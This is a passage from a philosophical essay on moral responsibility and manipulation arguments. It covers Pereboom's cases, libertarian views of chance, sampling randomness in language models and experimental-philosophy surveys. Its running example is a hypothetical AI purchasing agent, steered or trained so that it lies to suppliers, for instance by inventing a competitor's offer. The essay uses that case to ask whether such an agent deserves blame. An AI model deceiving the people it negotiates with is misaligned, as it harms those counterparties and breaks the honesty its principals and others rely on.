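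A seed doesn't control these numerical effects. Engineers can remove most of them by fixing the order of the calculations, but this usually slows the computation. The effects are tiny and rarely matter, but they can reverse the ranking of two word-pieces with almost equal scores, and the rest of the reply then builds on a different one.

All of this randomness is compatible with determinism. If the software takes its seed from the computer's clock, the time of day determines every "random" draw that follows. The order in which processors finish also has ordinary physical causes, even if nobody can predict it. Pereboom's explanation therefore still covers Model 1 when a draw is pseudo-random, because the seed is another factor that helps determine the lie and that the model doesn't control. For the lie to be undetermined, determinism would have to be false and engineers would need a source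 of real physical chance, such as a device that measures quantum events.

### The random draw

At each step, a language model gives every word-piece in its vocabulary a score. The software turns the scores *s* into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to 1. T is the *temperature*, which whoever runs the model can usually set.

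Suppose there are only three word-pieces, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5, dividing by T doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become 87%, 12% and 2% after rounding. Lowering the temperature favours the word-piece with the highest score, while raising it to 2 brings the probabilities closer together, at 51%, 31% and 19%. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the word-piece with the highest score instead. Models 1 to 4 work this way, so only the numerical effects can make two runs on the same prompt differ.

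At higher temperatures, the small chances of picking a less likely word-piece add up. If the most likely word-piece has a probability of 99% at every step of a 300-piece reply, the software has only about a 5% chance of picking it every time. Most of these less likely picks change only the wording, but some change the substance. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, explicitly endorsed Anthropic's constitution in only about half of its answers to the same question.

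### Manipulated but not determined

Suppose engineers steer Model 1 towards selfishness as before, but a quantum device now supplies the random draws, so the lie is no longer determined. It would be surprising if this made the model blameworthy. Philosophers have used similar stories about human beings to question Pereboom's explanation. In these *parallel cases*, somebody manipulates an agent without determining what the agent does.

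The simplest kind, as De Marco and Cyr describe it, takes a standard manipulation case and adds a small chance that the victim will fall unconscious just before deciding. He stays awake and does what the manipulators wanted. Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, gives a similar case about Ernie, whom a goddess designed as a fertilised egg. Every few seconds, there is a small chance that something in his design will incapacitate him. It never does, and he carries out her whole plan.

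Mele had rewritten Pereboom's own cases along these lines in 2005. He thought the victims still seemed unfree even though nothing determined what they did, and concluded that determination can't be the best explanation of their lack of freedom. Kearns is less sure, and calls it "far from obvious" that his undetermined Ernie is unfree.

An incompatibilist could answer that a chance of fainting is the wrong kind of chance. If Plum decides anything, he decides to kill White, so the manipulation still settles which decision he makes. This answer works less well against a case that De Marco and Cyr adapt from Mele. Paru is as gentle as Sally was, but dislikes her twin neighbours, Peter and Pecker. Manipulators give her a killer's values overnight. The next day, the past and the laws of nature leave it open whether she will choose to kill Peter, choose to kill Pecker or fall unconscious. She chooses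 to kill Peter. She could have made a different decision in exactly the same circumstances, as many libertarians require, but she still seems blameless.

Both of Paru's possible decisions are terrible, so one might still suspect that she needed a decent alternative. The purchasing agent can be given one if the steering leaves it a 90% chance of inventing a competitor's offer and a 10% chance of bargaining honestly. If the draw then leads it to lie, anyone who excuses the agent when the steering guarantees the lie will probably excuse it here too, because it had no more control over the odds or the draw than over the steering that guaranteed the lie.

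Cases like these are also relevant to how much a manipulator has to know. Deery and Nahmias argue that manipulation arguments need a manipulator who can predict the victim's behaviour perfectly. De Marco and Cyr point out that if the victims in parallel cases aren't responsible, less than perfect prediction may be enough. This matters for AI because engineers who steer or train a model can rarely be certain of the result.

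### What parallel cases do to the explanation

If Paru is blameless, libertarians can't use manipulation arguments against compatibilists without facing the same problem. Matt King, whose argument De Marco and Cyr summarise, thinks libertarians need an explanation that covers both determined and undetermined victims. If they say the manipulation excuses the victim, they have identified a difference between the victim and ordinary determined people. If they say instead that the victim isn't the source of the action, they need an account of sources that excludes everyone in a deterministic world but includes some people in an indeterministic one. Compatibilists have no reason to accept such an account in advance.

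Kearns poses a related dilemma for anyone who argues from manipulation to incompatibilism. Either the manipulation helps to make the victim unfree or it doesn't. If it doesn't, the determined agent should still seem unfree when the manipulation is removed or fails. Kearns imagines that the goddess makes a slight mistake, so that Ernie discovers her plan, rebels and lives a completely different life. His world is still deterministic, but Kearns thinks only a committed incompatibilist would call him unfree. If the manipulation does help, it works either together with determinism or independently of it. If they work together, determinism alone isn't enough to make someone unfree. If manipulation works independently, we have to compare undetermined victims with ordinary determined people, and Kearns sees little reason to think the two are alike.

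In a similar example for a model, developers want a purchasing agent that lies and choose its training accordingly, but they misjudge the effect and the agent turns out scrupulously honest. When a supplier forgets to charge for a delivery, the agent points out the error. If we are inclined to praise this agent but not to blame one whose developers got the liar they wanted, then whether the plan succeeded is affecting our verdict, since training determined both agents to the same extent. Pereboom can reply that these reactions are inconsistent, and that his example of a machine no one designed shows we can excuse Plum even when no one's plan has succeeded.

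Parallel cases threaten Pereboom less than they threaten libertarians, because he thinks undetermined agents lack responsibility too. He can agree that Paru is blameless, but he then needs a second explanation, since his principle about deterministic processes doesn't apply to her. Mickelson and Levy's appeal to constitutive luck covers both Plum and Paru, because neither chose to be the kind of person who would kill. That is an advantage if we want the best explanation of all these cases together.

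There is also less evidence about agents who are designed from the beginning. Paru had a life of her own before the manipulators changed her. De Marco and Cyr know of only one detailed parallel case in which someone designs an agent from the beginning, and they think it is difficult to write one in which the agent meets the usual libertarian conditions and still seems blameless. Parallel cases may therefore show only that manipulation partway through life is as much a problem for libertarians as for compatibilists. Model 2 is closer to a designed agent, because it has a selfish objective from the start. If a random draw decides whether Model 2 lies, a libertarian can say that it never met the conditions for free action, and so doesn't have to treat it as a counterexample to them.

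### Pereboom on undetermined decisions

The second explanation that Pereboom needs comes from his *disappearing agent argument*. It targets *event-causal libertarianism*, the view that free decisions are caused only by events, such as having a desire at a certain time, and that these events don't determine the decision. *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection* describes someone whose moral motives favour one decision and whose self-interest favours the other equally strongly. The events leading up to the decision make each outcome equally probable, so they don't settle which decision occurs. On this view nothing else has any causal influence, so the agent doesn't settle it either, and lacks the control that blame requires.

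Pereboom uses *settle* to mean determining which option occurs and making the difference as to which one does. He says the determining needn't be causal, though an event-causal libertarian has to treat it as causal. Evenly balanced motives are only his clearest example. Events that make one decision 90% probable and the other 10% also don't settle which will occur.

Mark Balaguer defends event-causal libertarianism with the example of Ralph, who is torn between staying in Mayberry and moving to New York. Suppose God rolls the universe back and replays the decision 100 times, and Ralph chooses New York about 50 times. Balaguer says Ralph does the choosing in every replay, and we couldn't ask for more control over a torn decision. Pereboom answers that on an event-causal view, "Ralph chooses New York" can only mean that certain desires and beliefs of his cause the decision. His other desires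 and beliefs were just as likely to cause him to stay, so calling the result Ralph's choice doesn't identify anything that settled it.

Engineers can carry out this thought experiment with a language model by restoring the same text and internal state and making a new random draw. If the purchasing agent lies in 50 of 100 replays, its reasons explain why it might lie and why it might tell the truth. They don't explain why it lied in replay 17 and told the truth in replay 18, because the reasons were the same both times. The difference came from the randomly generated number, which the agent did not influence.

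Pereboom used to make a simpler argument, that chance merely loosens the "causal net" around a decision and gives the agent no additional control. He gave it up in response to Christopher Franklin. Pereboom accepts that an agent, as a whole, might cause decisions directly even in a deterministic world where outside factors determine her to do so. He also accepts that if nothing determined her to use this power, she might have the control that blame requires. Removing determination could therefore make such an agent responsible, so he can't hold that loosening the net never adds control.

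Agents who cause their decisions directly would escape the disappearing agent argument, because they would settle those decisions themselves. Pereboom objects that such agents fit badly with physics. Suppose the laws of nature give the physical part of a certain kind of action a probability of 32%. Over many cases, we should expect it to happen about 32% of the time. If agents were settling each case, it would be a wild coincidence for their free choices to keep matching that figure. The same reasoning can be applied to a model. If the software picks a word-piece with a probability of 24% in about 24% of many thousands of draws, it is hard to believe that the model as a whole is choosing each time and just happens to match the formula.

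Philosophers also disagree about what settling a decision involves. *On a Disappearing Agent Argument* contends that Pereboom hasn't shown that event-causal libertarians cannot account for the control that free decisions require. Randolph Clarke thinks an agent settles the matter by making the decision, and that nothing earlier needs to have settled it. Pereboom accepts that the word can be used that way, but he is asking about control, and he doesn't think the occurrence of a decision explains how anyone controlled it. This reply is persuasive if control means being able to bring about one outcome rather than the other. Someone who thinks control requires less, such as only that the agent acts for reasons she had, can still blame her after a random draw, but has little reason to insist on indeterminism.

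### Does a random draw make a machine free?

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) argued that certain artificial agents are free in one sense, because nothing determines in advance what they will do. They also thought that such agents could have chosen differently, because they interact with their surroundings, have information, work independently and can adapt. However, they separated moral agency from responsibility, holding that a machine can be the source of good or evil actions without being open to blame, because it lacks the necessary psychology. Their claim about freedom therefore doesn't conflict directly with Pereboom's conclusion about desert.

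Courtenage takes non-determinism here to mean randomness, and gives two reasons why it doesn't free a machine from its design. First, a random result isn't an intention. A person who rolls a die to decide between two actions can be responsible for the outcome, because she chose to roll the die and to do what it indicated. A machine's designers made both choices for it. Second, chance only selects among the options the design allows. If a manipulator ensures that Y can conceive only of harming Z or harming W, leaving the choice of victim open doesn't make Y free.

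The first reply works well against the random draws that produce each word-piece, since no model decides to have its words drawn at random. It works less well if the purchasing agent can run programs and writes one that tosses a virtual coin to decide whether to bluff, because this agent resembles the person with the die. Courtenage would answer that the decision to toss the coin also came from the agent's design. That may be so, but this answer relies on his general argument about design, and the point about randomness adds little to it.

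His second reply needs some adjustment for language models. The temperature formula never gives any word-piece a probability of zero, so strictly speaking the model can write anything, but in practice the design still rules out a great deal. At T = 1, a word-piece whose score is 20 below the highest score is about 500 million times less probable than the one with the highest score. If an honest reply had odds like that, the model would almost never give it.

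Keshet reaches a similar conclusion without relying on manipulation. He argues that randomness makes a model's output indeterminate but doesn't make the model its author, because the model doesn't evaluate the alternatives or commit to the one the software draws. He says the same of systems that write several candidate answers and keep the most frequent one, since counting answers isn't the same as recognising one as better supported.

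Keshet is right that a draw isn't a choice, but a system that uses draws could still make choices elsewhere. Suppose the purchasing agent lies in 99 of 100 replays, in slightly different words each time. The draws affect its wording but have almost no influence on whether it lies. Whatever led it to lie was already in the calculation that produced the scores. A human speaker's exact words may also depend on random activity in nerve cells, and we wouldn't excuse a liar for that reason. Keshet's point about sampling shows that randomness can't give agency to a system that lacks it, but he still needs his argument about intrinsic intentionality to show that language models lack it.

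List looks for openness at the level where we describe a system by its beliefs and goals, rather than by its circuits. Many different states of the circuits can realise the same beliefs and goals. The exact state of the circuits may allow only one next step, while the beliefs and goals alone are compatible with several actions. A system can therefore be deterministic at the lower level and indeterministic at the level where we describe it as choosing, which List thinks is the one that matters for free will. He doesn't think free will requires unpredictability either. His friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink because they know what he likes, but he still has a choice.

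For example, suppose the purchasing agent has the same beliefs and goals in two runs, but lies when the seed is 7 and tells the truth when it is 8. Someone who knows only its beliefs and goals has to say that it could do either, while someone who also knows the seed can work out which it will do. On List's view, we use "could" in the first person's sense when we explain what agents do, so the agent could do either whether the generator is pseudo-random or quantum.

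This is a good answer to the worry that determinism removes the ability to do otherwise, but a weaker one to Pereboom, who is concerned with the source of an action. Describing the agent without mentioning the seed doesn't stop the seed from helping to determine the lie, or give the agent any control over it. Pereboom can accept everything List says about levels and still hold that the agent doesn't deserve blame.

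### What Kane would ask for

Robert Kane's event-causal libertarianism is the most developed attempt to explain how an undetermined decision could be an agent's own. In his best-known example, a businesswoman on her way to work sees someone being assaulted. She wants to stop and help, but she also wants to keep going for the sake of her career. Kane describes her as trying to make both choices at once. The conflict creates indeterminacy in her brain, and each effort makes the other less certain to succeed. Whichever effort succeeds, she has done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons.

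Kane calls choices of this kind *self-forming* because they help make people what they are. He allows that an honest person's character may determine that she tells the truth on a later occasion. She can still be responsible, provided her character came partly from earlier self-forming choices.

Sampling supplies the indeterminacy that Kane requires, if its source is truly random, but little else that he requires. The randomness comes from a separate generator and has no connection with any conflict of motives. The same procedure picks between "big" and "large" and between a lie and the truth. Sampling does partly resemble what Kane describes, because draws matter most when the leading scores are close, and a conflict between honesty and profit could bring them close together. But close scores aren't evidence that the model is trying to do both things. The training text might just have contained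 honest and dishonest negotiators in similar numbers.

A self-forming choice must also have a lasting effect on the chooser. Once the software samples the first words of a lie, they become part of the text, and the agent may defend the lie for the rest of the conversation. If the weights are fixed, however, the choice doesn't affect how the agent treats the next supplier. Reinforcement learning is closer to Kane's idea, because the attempts a model happens to make help change its later dispositions. But a grader decides which attempts to reinforce, whereas nobody else decides how stopping to help will affect the businesswoman's character.

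A system could in principle have competing aims that it pursued as its own, real indeterminacy arising from the competition, and a way for the outcome to shape its later character that didn't depend on someone else's approval. Pereboom would still object that nothing about the businesswoman settles which effort wins, and the objection would apply equally to the system. Appealing to her deeper preferences wouldn't help. Laura Ekstrom identifies the agent with such preferences, but Pereboom replies by imagining that they are evenly balanced too.

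### Chance in values and chance in acts

Suppose developers train ten copies of the purchasing agent that differ only in their random seeds, and put each copy through the same negotiation 100 times. Overall, the copies lie in half of the negotiations. This could happen because five copies always lie and five never do, or because every copy lies about half the time. In the first case, chance affected which values the copies acquired, and those values determined what they did. In the second, the copies have much the same dispositions, and chance determines whether a copy lies in a given negotiation.

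Chance in the formation of values weakens the makers' control. If they couldn't foresee which copies would become liars, they are less like the goddess who designed Ernie, and some manipulator-focused views would give the lying copies less of an excuse. But a copy whose dishonesty goes back to a quantum event during training had no more control over its values than one whose makers chose them. It matters little to Pereboom whether the factors beyond an agent's control include a random event, if everything from that event to the lie is determined.

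Chance in a single act raises a different problem. Suppose two of the copies that lie half the time have identical weights and prompts, and a quantum draw leads one to lie to a supplier while the other tells the truth. If only the copy that lied deserves blame, what it deserves depends on a draw that neither copy influenced. We could instead judge both by their shared readiness to lie, but basic desert is about what an agent knowingly did, and the truthful copy did nothing wrong.

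Compatibilists already face a version of this problem with people, because whether a careless driver hits a pedestrian can depend on whether one happens to step into the road. Many compatibilists accept that luck can affect what people are to blame for. They can say the same about the two copies, as long as the first copy had reasons to lie and lied for those reasons. The draw would then be one more piece of luck, and would neither increase nor reduce the copy's responsibility.

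## What experiments show about people's judgements

The four-case argument begins from the intuition that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1, so it matters whether people without a theory to defend share that intuition. Experimental philosophers try to find out. Björnsson's *Experimental philosophy and moral responsibility* defines their method as measuring people's judgements, typically those of non-philosophers, to help answer philosophical questions. In the usual study, people read a short story and rate their agreement with statements about it from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

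Someone might excuse a manipulated killer for any of three reasons. She may think people aren't responsible for actions that outside factors determine. She may object that somebody else planned the killing. Or she may imagine that the manipulation damaged the killer's mind, for example by leaving him ignorant or suppressing his real values. Pereboom needs something like the first reason, because a compatibilist can easily accept the third and can try to build a theory on the second.

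### Pereboom's cases in a survey

In *Pereboom and premises*, Feltz (2013) tested the four cases themselves. About 40 people read all four in order, with Plum replaced by a killer called Bill. In Case 1, neuroscientists had created Bill and directly manipulated all his decisions, as in Pereboom's 2001 version. After each case, people rated six statements, including that Bill killed Mrs White of his own free will, that he was blameworthy and that he deserved punishment.

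The average ratings were 3.88 for Case 1, 4.28 for Case 2, 4.91 for Case 3 and 5.71 for Case 4. The gap between the first and last cases is slightly more than one standard deviation. On average, people excused Bill only in Case 1, and only barely. Feltz concludes that the pattern doesn't support Pereboom's predictions.

The ratings count against the view that Bill is obviously innocent in Case 1, but one of the six statements probably raised the averages. It was that Bill should be prevented from killing Mrs White, and Pereboom would agree with that in every case, as would anyone else who thinks Bill is blameless.

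The rise in blame from case to case is weaker evidence against the argument than it may seem. In *Traditional and Experimental Approaches to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, Björnsson and Pereboom reply that incompatibilists expect people's immediate reactions to differ between Case 1 and Case 4, but claim that nobody can justify the difference. To test that claim, researchers would have to ask people why they blamed Bill in one case and not another, and then see whether they changed their minds.

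Ratings rose by 0.40, 0.63 and 0.80 over the three steps, so no single step accounts for most of the change. We would expect roughly this pattern if people were responding to several features that disappear one after another, as in Herdova's account of what makes an agent somebody's tool.

Feltz also found that emotionally stable people were more likely to judge the manipulated Bill free and responsible, with correlations mostly around 0.3. Emotional stability has no obvious bearing on how well someone judges what people deserve. If a reader's temperament affects her verdict on Case 1, she has some reason to be less confident in it.

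### Damage to values and knowledge

*What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (Sripada 2011) argues that people excuse manipulated agents because they imagine psychological damage. Sripada gave 240 people a story in which Bill calmly weighs his options, kills Mrs White and wholeheartedly approves of it afterwards. Half then read that Dr Z, an expert in indoctrination, had taken Bill from an orphanage as a baby and scripted his childhood to make him kill her. The other half read that Dr Z had planned to do this, but a family adopted Bill instead, and he came to hate Mrs White by chance. In the second group, 91% agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with 36% in the first.

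Sripada also asked whether Bill had acted on false information, whether he knew that killing was wrong, and whether the killing reflected who he really was "deep down". Sripada then used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another could operate through a third. If people who give the same answers about damage also give the same answers about free will, whichever story they read, beliefs about damage could account for the whole difference between the groups. In Sripada's data, these beliefs accounted for 82% of the difference, and the rest was not statistically significant.

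The 82% figure should be treated with caution. Two of the three statements about Bill's real self mention Dr Z, and one is that Bill killed "only because Dr. Z wanted him to". People who had just read that Dr Z never influenced Bill could hardly agree with that, whatever they thought about his real self. Their answers therefore partly reflect which story they had read.

The correlations also don't show which belief comes first. People might decide that Bill's real self didn't want to kill, and so conclude that he wasn't free. Or they might decide that Dr Z's scheme explains everything Bill did, conclude that he wasn't free, and only then say that the real Bill didn't want to kill. Björnsson's *Outsourcing the deep self* reports new data that favour the second order. Most of manipulation's effect on judgements of responsibility did not depend on worries about the agent's real self. Those worries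 came largely from the belief that outside factors ultimately explained the action, which is close to Pereboom's reason for excusing Plum.

Sripada's follow-up is better evidence, because it changed the story instead of relying only on people's answers about it. Another 120 people read the manipulation story with an extra paragraph in which Bill had learned about morality, knew the truth about Mrs White and wasn't acting on an irresistible impulse. Agreement that he killed her of his own free will rose from 36% to 66%. Agreement with the statements about ignorance and false information fell from an average of 63% to 30%, while agreement with those about his real self fell only from 38% to 32%.

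Many people in the first study had therefore imagined a more damaged Bill than Pereboom's argument allows. Pereboom stipulates that Plum can respond to moral reasons. Once a similar stipulation was clear, 66% of people thought Bill was free, which is still well below 91%. Sripada found that beliefs about Bill's real self could account for the remaining gap too, although this result has the same problems as the 82% figure.

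Dr Z also shapes a child through teaching and rewards rather than by pressing a button, and he intends one particular murder. This puts Bill somewhere between Cases 2 and 3. Fischer, who blames Plum from Case 2 onwards, could agree with the 66%. In the AI series, the closest match to Dr Z would be a developer who used preference-based training to produce one specific lie.

### The manipulator's intentions

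*Manipulating morality*, by Phillips and Shaw, reports experiments using a story in which a government influences people through their circumstances, without intervening in their brains. The government destroys farm machinery and food stores, and hungry industrial workers respond by raiding a village, where they steal food and kill people. In one version the government causes the shortage deliberately to start a war, and in the other it does so by accident. The workers know nothing about the government's plans, so their situation is the same in both versions.

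The 78 people in the first study nevertheless blamed the workers less when the government had intended the attack. The average rating was 4.35, compared with 5.32 when the shortage was an accident, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. In a second study, with 334 people, the government always intended an attack on a village called Shaki. The workers' average blame rating was 3.89 when they attacked Shaki and 4.27 when they attacked a different village. This difference of only 0.22 standard deviations just reached statistical significance.

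De Marco and Cyr use unplanned killings as counterexamples to manipulator-focused views. They assume that an agent who is blameless for a planned killing is just as blameless for an unplanned one. Phillips and Shaw's participants didn't entirely share that assumption. By the same pattern, people might blame Model 2 slightly less for lying to the supplier its makers had in mind than for lying to one they had never heard of.

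In the second study, the government received the same blame whichever village the workers attacked. This counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of blame to hand out, so that the workers get less when the government gets more. Phillips and Shaw then tested that idea with 189 people and again with 405, using four different stories. Agreement that the distant party had "made" the workers or their counterparts do it, or caused them to do it, explained why people blamed them less, while ratings of how badly the distant party had behaved did not. A further study with 300 people addressed the possibility that participants imagined harsher circumstances when someone had planned them, and Phillips and Shaw conclude that this doesn't explain the effect.

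Someone who intends to bring about an attack usually also meets other conditions, such as knowing that it will happen. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, separated these features in seven experiments, each with 480 people and variations on the same six stories. In one story, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops something into a cup of coffee far below, which leads a businessman to jump up and knock over a table, killing a man. The researchers added one feature at a time to whatever set off the chain of events. They averaged people's ratings of the businessman's causal role, free will, moral responsibility and blameworthiness.

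The table gives the ratings for the second person in the chain, in the versions where his part was more deliberate. He intends the death in the first row and the last three.

| What the researchers added to the first cause | Second person's rating without it | Rating with it | Drop in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the features below, compared with an animal, object or robot | 5.74 | 3.52 | 1.61 |
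| Being human | 2.77 | 2.75 | 0.01 |
| Acting intentionally | 3.96 | 3.63 | 0.21 |
| Foreseeing the second person's action | 3.92 | 4.20 | −0.17 |
| Intending the second person's action | 5.83 | 5.47 | 0.24 |
| Intending the death | 5.44 | 4.87 | 0.35 |
| Bypassing the second person's reasoning | 5.42 | 3.63 | 1.17 |

Murray and Lombrozo found no significant effect of being human, acting intentionally or foreseeing the other person's action. The effect of acting intentionally narrowly missed significance, so the boundary between features that matter and those that don't may be less sharp than it seems. Bypassing clearly mattered most, and only the two experiments that included it brought the deliberate killer's average rating below neutral.

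Some of the smaller effects may have little to do with manipulation. When the businessman intended to kill Cedric, people also judged the tourist less responsible, although that intention could not have caused the tourist's earlier action. People may assign each killer a little less responsibility when there are two. Bypassing was different, because it lowered the manipulated person's rating far more than that person's own intentions lowered the manipulator's.

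Murray and Lombrozo use this result against manipulation arguments. If the manipulator bypasses the victim's reasoning, people excuse the victim, but ordinary determinism doesn't involve bypassing, so it differs from this kind of manipulation in a relevant way. If the manipulator doesn't bypass the victim's reasoning, people hold the victim responsible, so the argument can't start from the judgement that the victim is excused.

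The bypassing experiment also changed whether the killing fit the businessman's existing character. Without bypassing, the tourist drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills Cedric because he would rather kill someone than be scalded, so he must already have been a horrible man. With bypassing, the tourist drops in a pill containing a drug that makes the businessman desperately want to kill. People may have excused him partly because the wish was so unlike him. In that respect he is more like Sally, whose values psychologists replaced overnight, than Plum, who was often selfish before anyone pressed a button. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how people would judge the purchasing agent in Model 1, which often bargains hard and receives only a moderate push.

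### Manipulation without a manipulator

Pereboom's undesigned machine is supposed to show that we would excuse Plum even if nobody had intended the murder. It is difficult to use in a survey, because people who read about a sophisticated machine tend to think of somebody who designed it. Murray and Lombrozo describe a study in which Feltz replaced the neuroscientists in the first two cases with a brain tumour. People excused Bill significantly less when the manipulation came from a tumour than when it came from neuroscientists.

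An experiment by Björnsson, which he and Pereboom describe, had a different result. In the story, an infection slowly makes a man more selfish without undermining his capacities as an agent. The story also prompted readers to see the man's behaviour as depending on the infection. Among 416 people, the infection reduced judgements of free will and moral responsibility as much as deliberate indoctrination did.

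The prompt could explain why the infection excused more than the tumour. Björnsson and Karl Persson propose that when we hold someone responsible, we see his motives as a normal explanation of what happened. If we attend instead to whatever produced the motives, they start to look like just another effect, and we become less inclined to blame him. On this proposal, a manipulator is especially effective at drawing attention to earlier causes, but an infection can do the same if the story emphasises it enough.

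That would help Pereboom with the step to Case 4, since determinism also provides earlier causes for every motive. It may not help enough. Attention to the infection made people less willing to blame the man, but we can't tell from this whether they were noticing something important or losing sight of his reasons. The infection also changed him gradually, whereas ordinary Plum underwent no such change.

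A similar dispute concerns determinism itself. Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray suggest that many people who think determinism rules out responsibility have misunderstood it. They found that such people also tended to agree that, in a deterministic world, what a person wants has no effect on what she does. Determinism doesn't imply this. In Case 4, for example, Plum's desires cause the murder even though something else caused them.

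Björnsson and Pereboom answer that someone could agree that a person's wants have no effect without making this mistake. She might mean that the wants add nothing that earlier events hadn't already settled. In two surveys, Björnsson included a clearer statement, that earlier events cause an action by affecting what the agent believes and wants. Most people accepted it, and accepting it did not make them less likely to say that wants have no effect. David Rose and Shaun Nichols also reanalysed the kind of data Nahmias and Murray had used, and found that it fitted better with the idea that people first deny responsibility and then infer that the person's wants made no difference.

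Still, determinism has less effect in surveys than in Pereboom's argument. Feltz's participants read Case 4 just after three stories about manipulation, and their average rating of 5.71 was still well on the side of holding Bill responsible. In the experiments, responsibility ratings drop most when someone intervenes directly in a person's mind or controls his whole upbringing. A distant planner's intentions have smaller effects, and background causes seem to matter mainly when something draws attention to them.

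### An experiment with machines

In all these studies, the manipulated killers are human. Robots appear in Murray and Lombrozo's experiments only as causes that intend nothing, in the same role as a pigeon that accidentally drops a nut. Björnsson and Pereboom assume that we don't hold thermostats and computers morally responsible. So we can't infer from these results whether people would respond to the purchasing agent's four histories as they do to Bill's.

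Murray and Lombrozo's data suggest that equal blame ratings for AI systems could be hard to interpret. When a startled dog replaced the businessman, and other non-humans replaced his counterparts in the other stories, their average rating was 2.61 if another non-human set off the events and 2.06 if a manipulator did. This drop is only a quarter as large as the drop for people who intended the death. The researchers point out that it may reflect a *floor effect*, since ratings already near the bottom of the scale can't fall much further. If people treat AI systems like thermostats and give them all a 2 for blame, Model 1 and Model 4 will get the same rating, but this won't show that people see no relevant difference between steering and ordinary text.

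A suitable experiment would vary the kind of agent and its history independently. All participants would read about the same lie to a supplier, told for the same selfish reasons. The liar would be a human buyer for some participants and an AI system for others. Each participant would also read one of the four histories, taken from Plum's cases for the human buyer and from Models 1 to 4 for the AI system.

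The researchers would also have to check how people pictured the agent. They could ask whether it understood that lying was wrong, acted for reasons of its own, could have responded to better reasons, and was conscious. But Sripada's study shows that such questions aren't enough on their own. People who don't want to blame a machine may say afterwards that it wasn't conscious. It would be better to add a third kind of agent, an AI system that the story describes as conscious and able to understand moral reasons. If people blamed this system more than the ordinary one, the description must have made the difference.

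Asking whether the agent is "morally responsible" would be too vague. A reader could say yes because she thinks the system should be corrected, or no because she thinks the company should pay. A better question would adapt Caruso and Morris's test for basic desert and ask whether it would be right to treat the agent even slightly worse for the lie if this did no good. Separate questions could cover retraining and compensation.

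The most informative result would be a comparison of how much direct manipulation changes blame for the human buyer and for the AI system described as conscious. Suppose the human buyer's blame rating is 5.7 with an ordinary history and 3.9 after direct manipulation, a gap of 1.8 points. If the gap is about the same for the AI system, people are probably applying one standard to both. If the AI system's rating is 5 with every history, they are willing to blame it but treat its origins as irrelevant. If its rating is 2 with every history, the description hasn't overcome their doubts about machines, and we can't learn from the experiment how they judge manipulation.

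Such an experiment would need about 125 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that one gap is half a standard deviation wider than another. Three kinds of agent and four histories make twelve groups, or about 1,500 people. Detecting a difference as small as the 0.22 in Phillips and Shaw's second study would require about 650 people in each group.

Two more versions would help with the disputes about the AI series. One would use the model that learned sharp dealing because of a software fault. If people excused this model as much as Model 3, the intentions of Model 3's trainers would not be what excuses it. In the other version, the steering would turn a scrupulously honest agent into a liar, instead of pushing one that already bargained hard. The story about the drugged businessman combines the effect of bypassing with the effect of a change in character, and this version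 would separate them.

### What surveys can do for a philosophical premise

Sripada thinks incompatibilists can't dismiss results like his. They could defend the claim that Plum is blameless in Case 1 without relying on intuitions, for instance with a general argument that determinism rules out free will. But that argument would apply directly to ordinary people, which would make the story about neuroscientists unnecessary. Since Pereboom uses the intuition that Plum is blameless to persuade people who haven't taken a side, their reactions to his case are relevant to whether the argument can succeed.

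Surveys can also correct for a bias among specialists. Björnsson notes that compatibilists may focus on the features of a case that make the agent seem responsible, while incompatibilists focus on the others. People with no theory to defend are less likely to do this. They may misread a story, but researchers can detect this and revise the story, as Sripada did by adding a paragraph.

Björnsson and Pereboom argue that whether determined agents deserve blame is a question about values, and that a majority can't settle it. The wording of the surveys is also a problem. Pereboom himself would answer yes if asked whether Plum is morally responsible in Case 1, because he denies only that Plum has basic desert responsibility. Even the phrase "deserves blame" doesn't have to refer to basic desert.

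Björnsson takes a milder view in his reply to Sripada. Earlier surveys suggest that people who call an agent morally responsible usually also say that he deserves blame, so Björnsson presumes, until there is evidence to the contrary, that they mean what philosophers are debating. This is reasonable when comparing two versions of one story, but less safe when counting how many people reject Pereboom's first premise, because anyone who uses "responsible" as Pereboom does in ordinary conversation would be counted against him.

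Experiments undermine an intuition most when they show that it depends on something the story rules out. If people excuse Bill because they think he never learned that killing is wrong, their reaction isn't evidence about Plum, who did learn it. If an undecided person reacted to Case 1 in this way, her feeling that Plum is blameless is much weaker evidence than it first seemed. The rise from 36% to 66% suggests that many people are in this position.

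Arguing from what influences people's judgements to what ought to influence them is harder. Phillips and Shaw's participants blamed the workers less when the village they attacked was the one the government had chosen. Someone with a manipulator-focused view can say that the participants were right to treat the controller's plan as important. A critic can reply that the participants made a mistake, since the government did the same things in both versions and the workers were just as hungry. The data fit both interpretations. Choosing between them requires knowing whether a plan the workers had never heard of could change what they deserve, which is the same question that Plum's case already raised.
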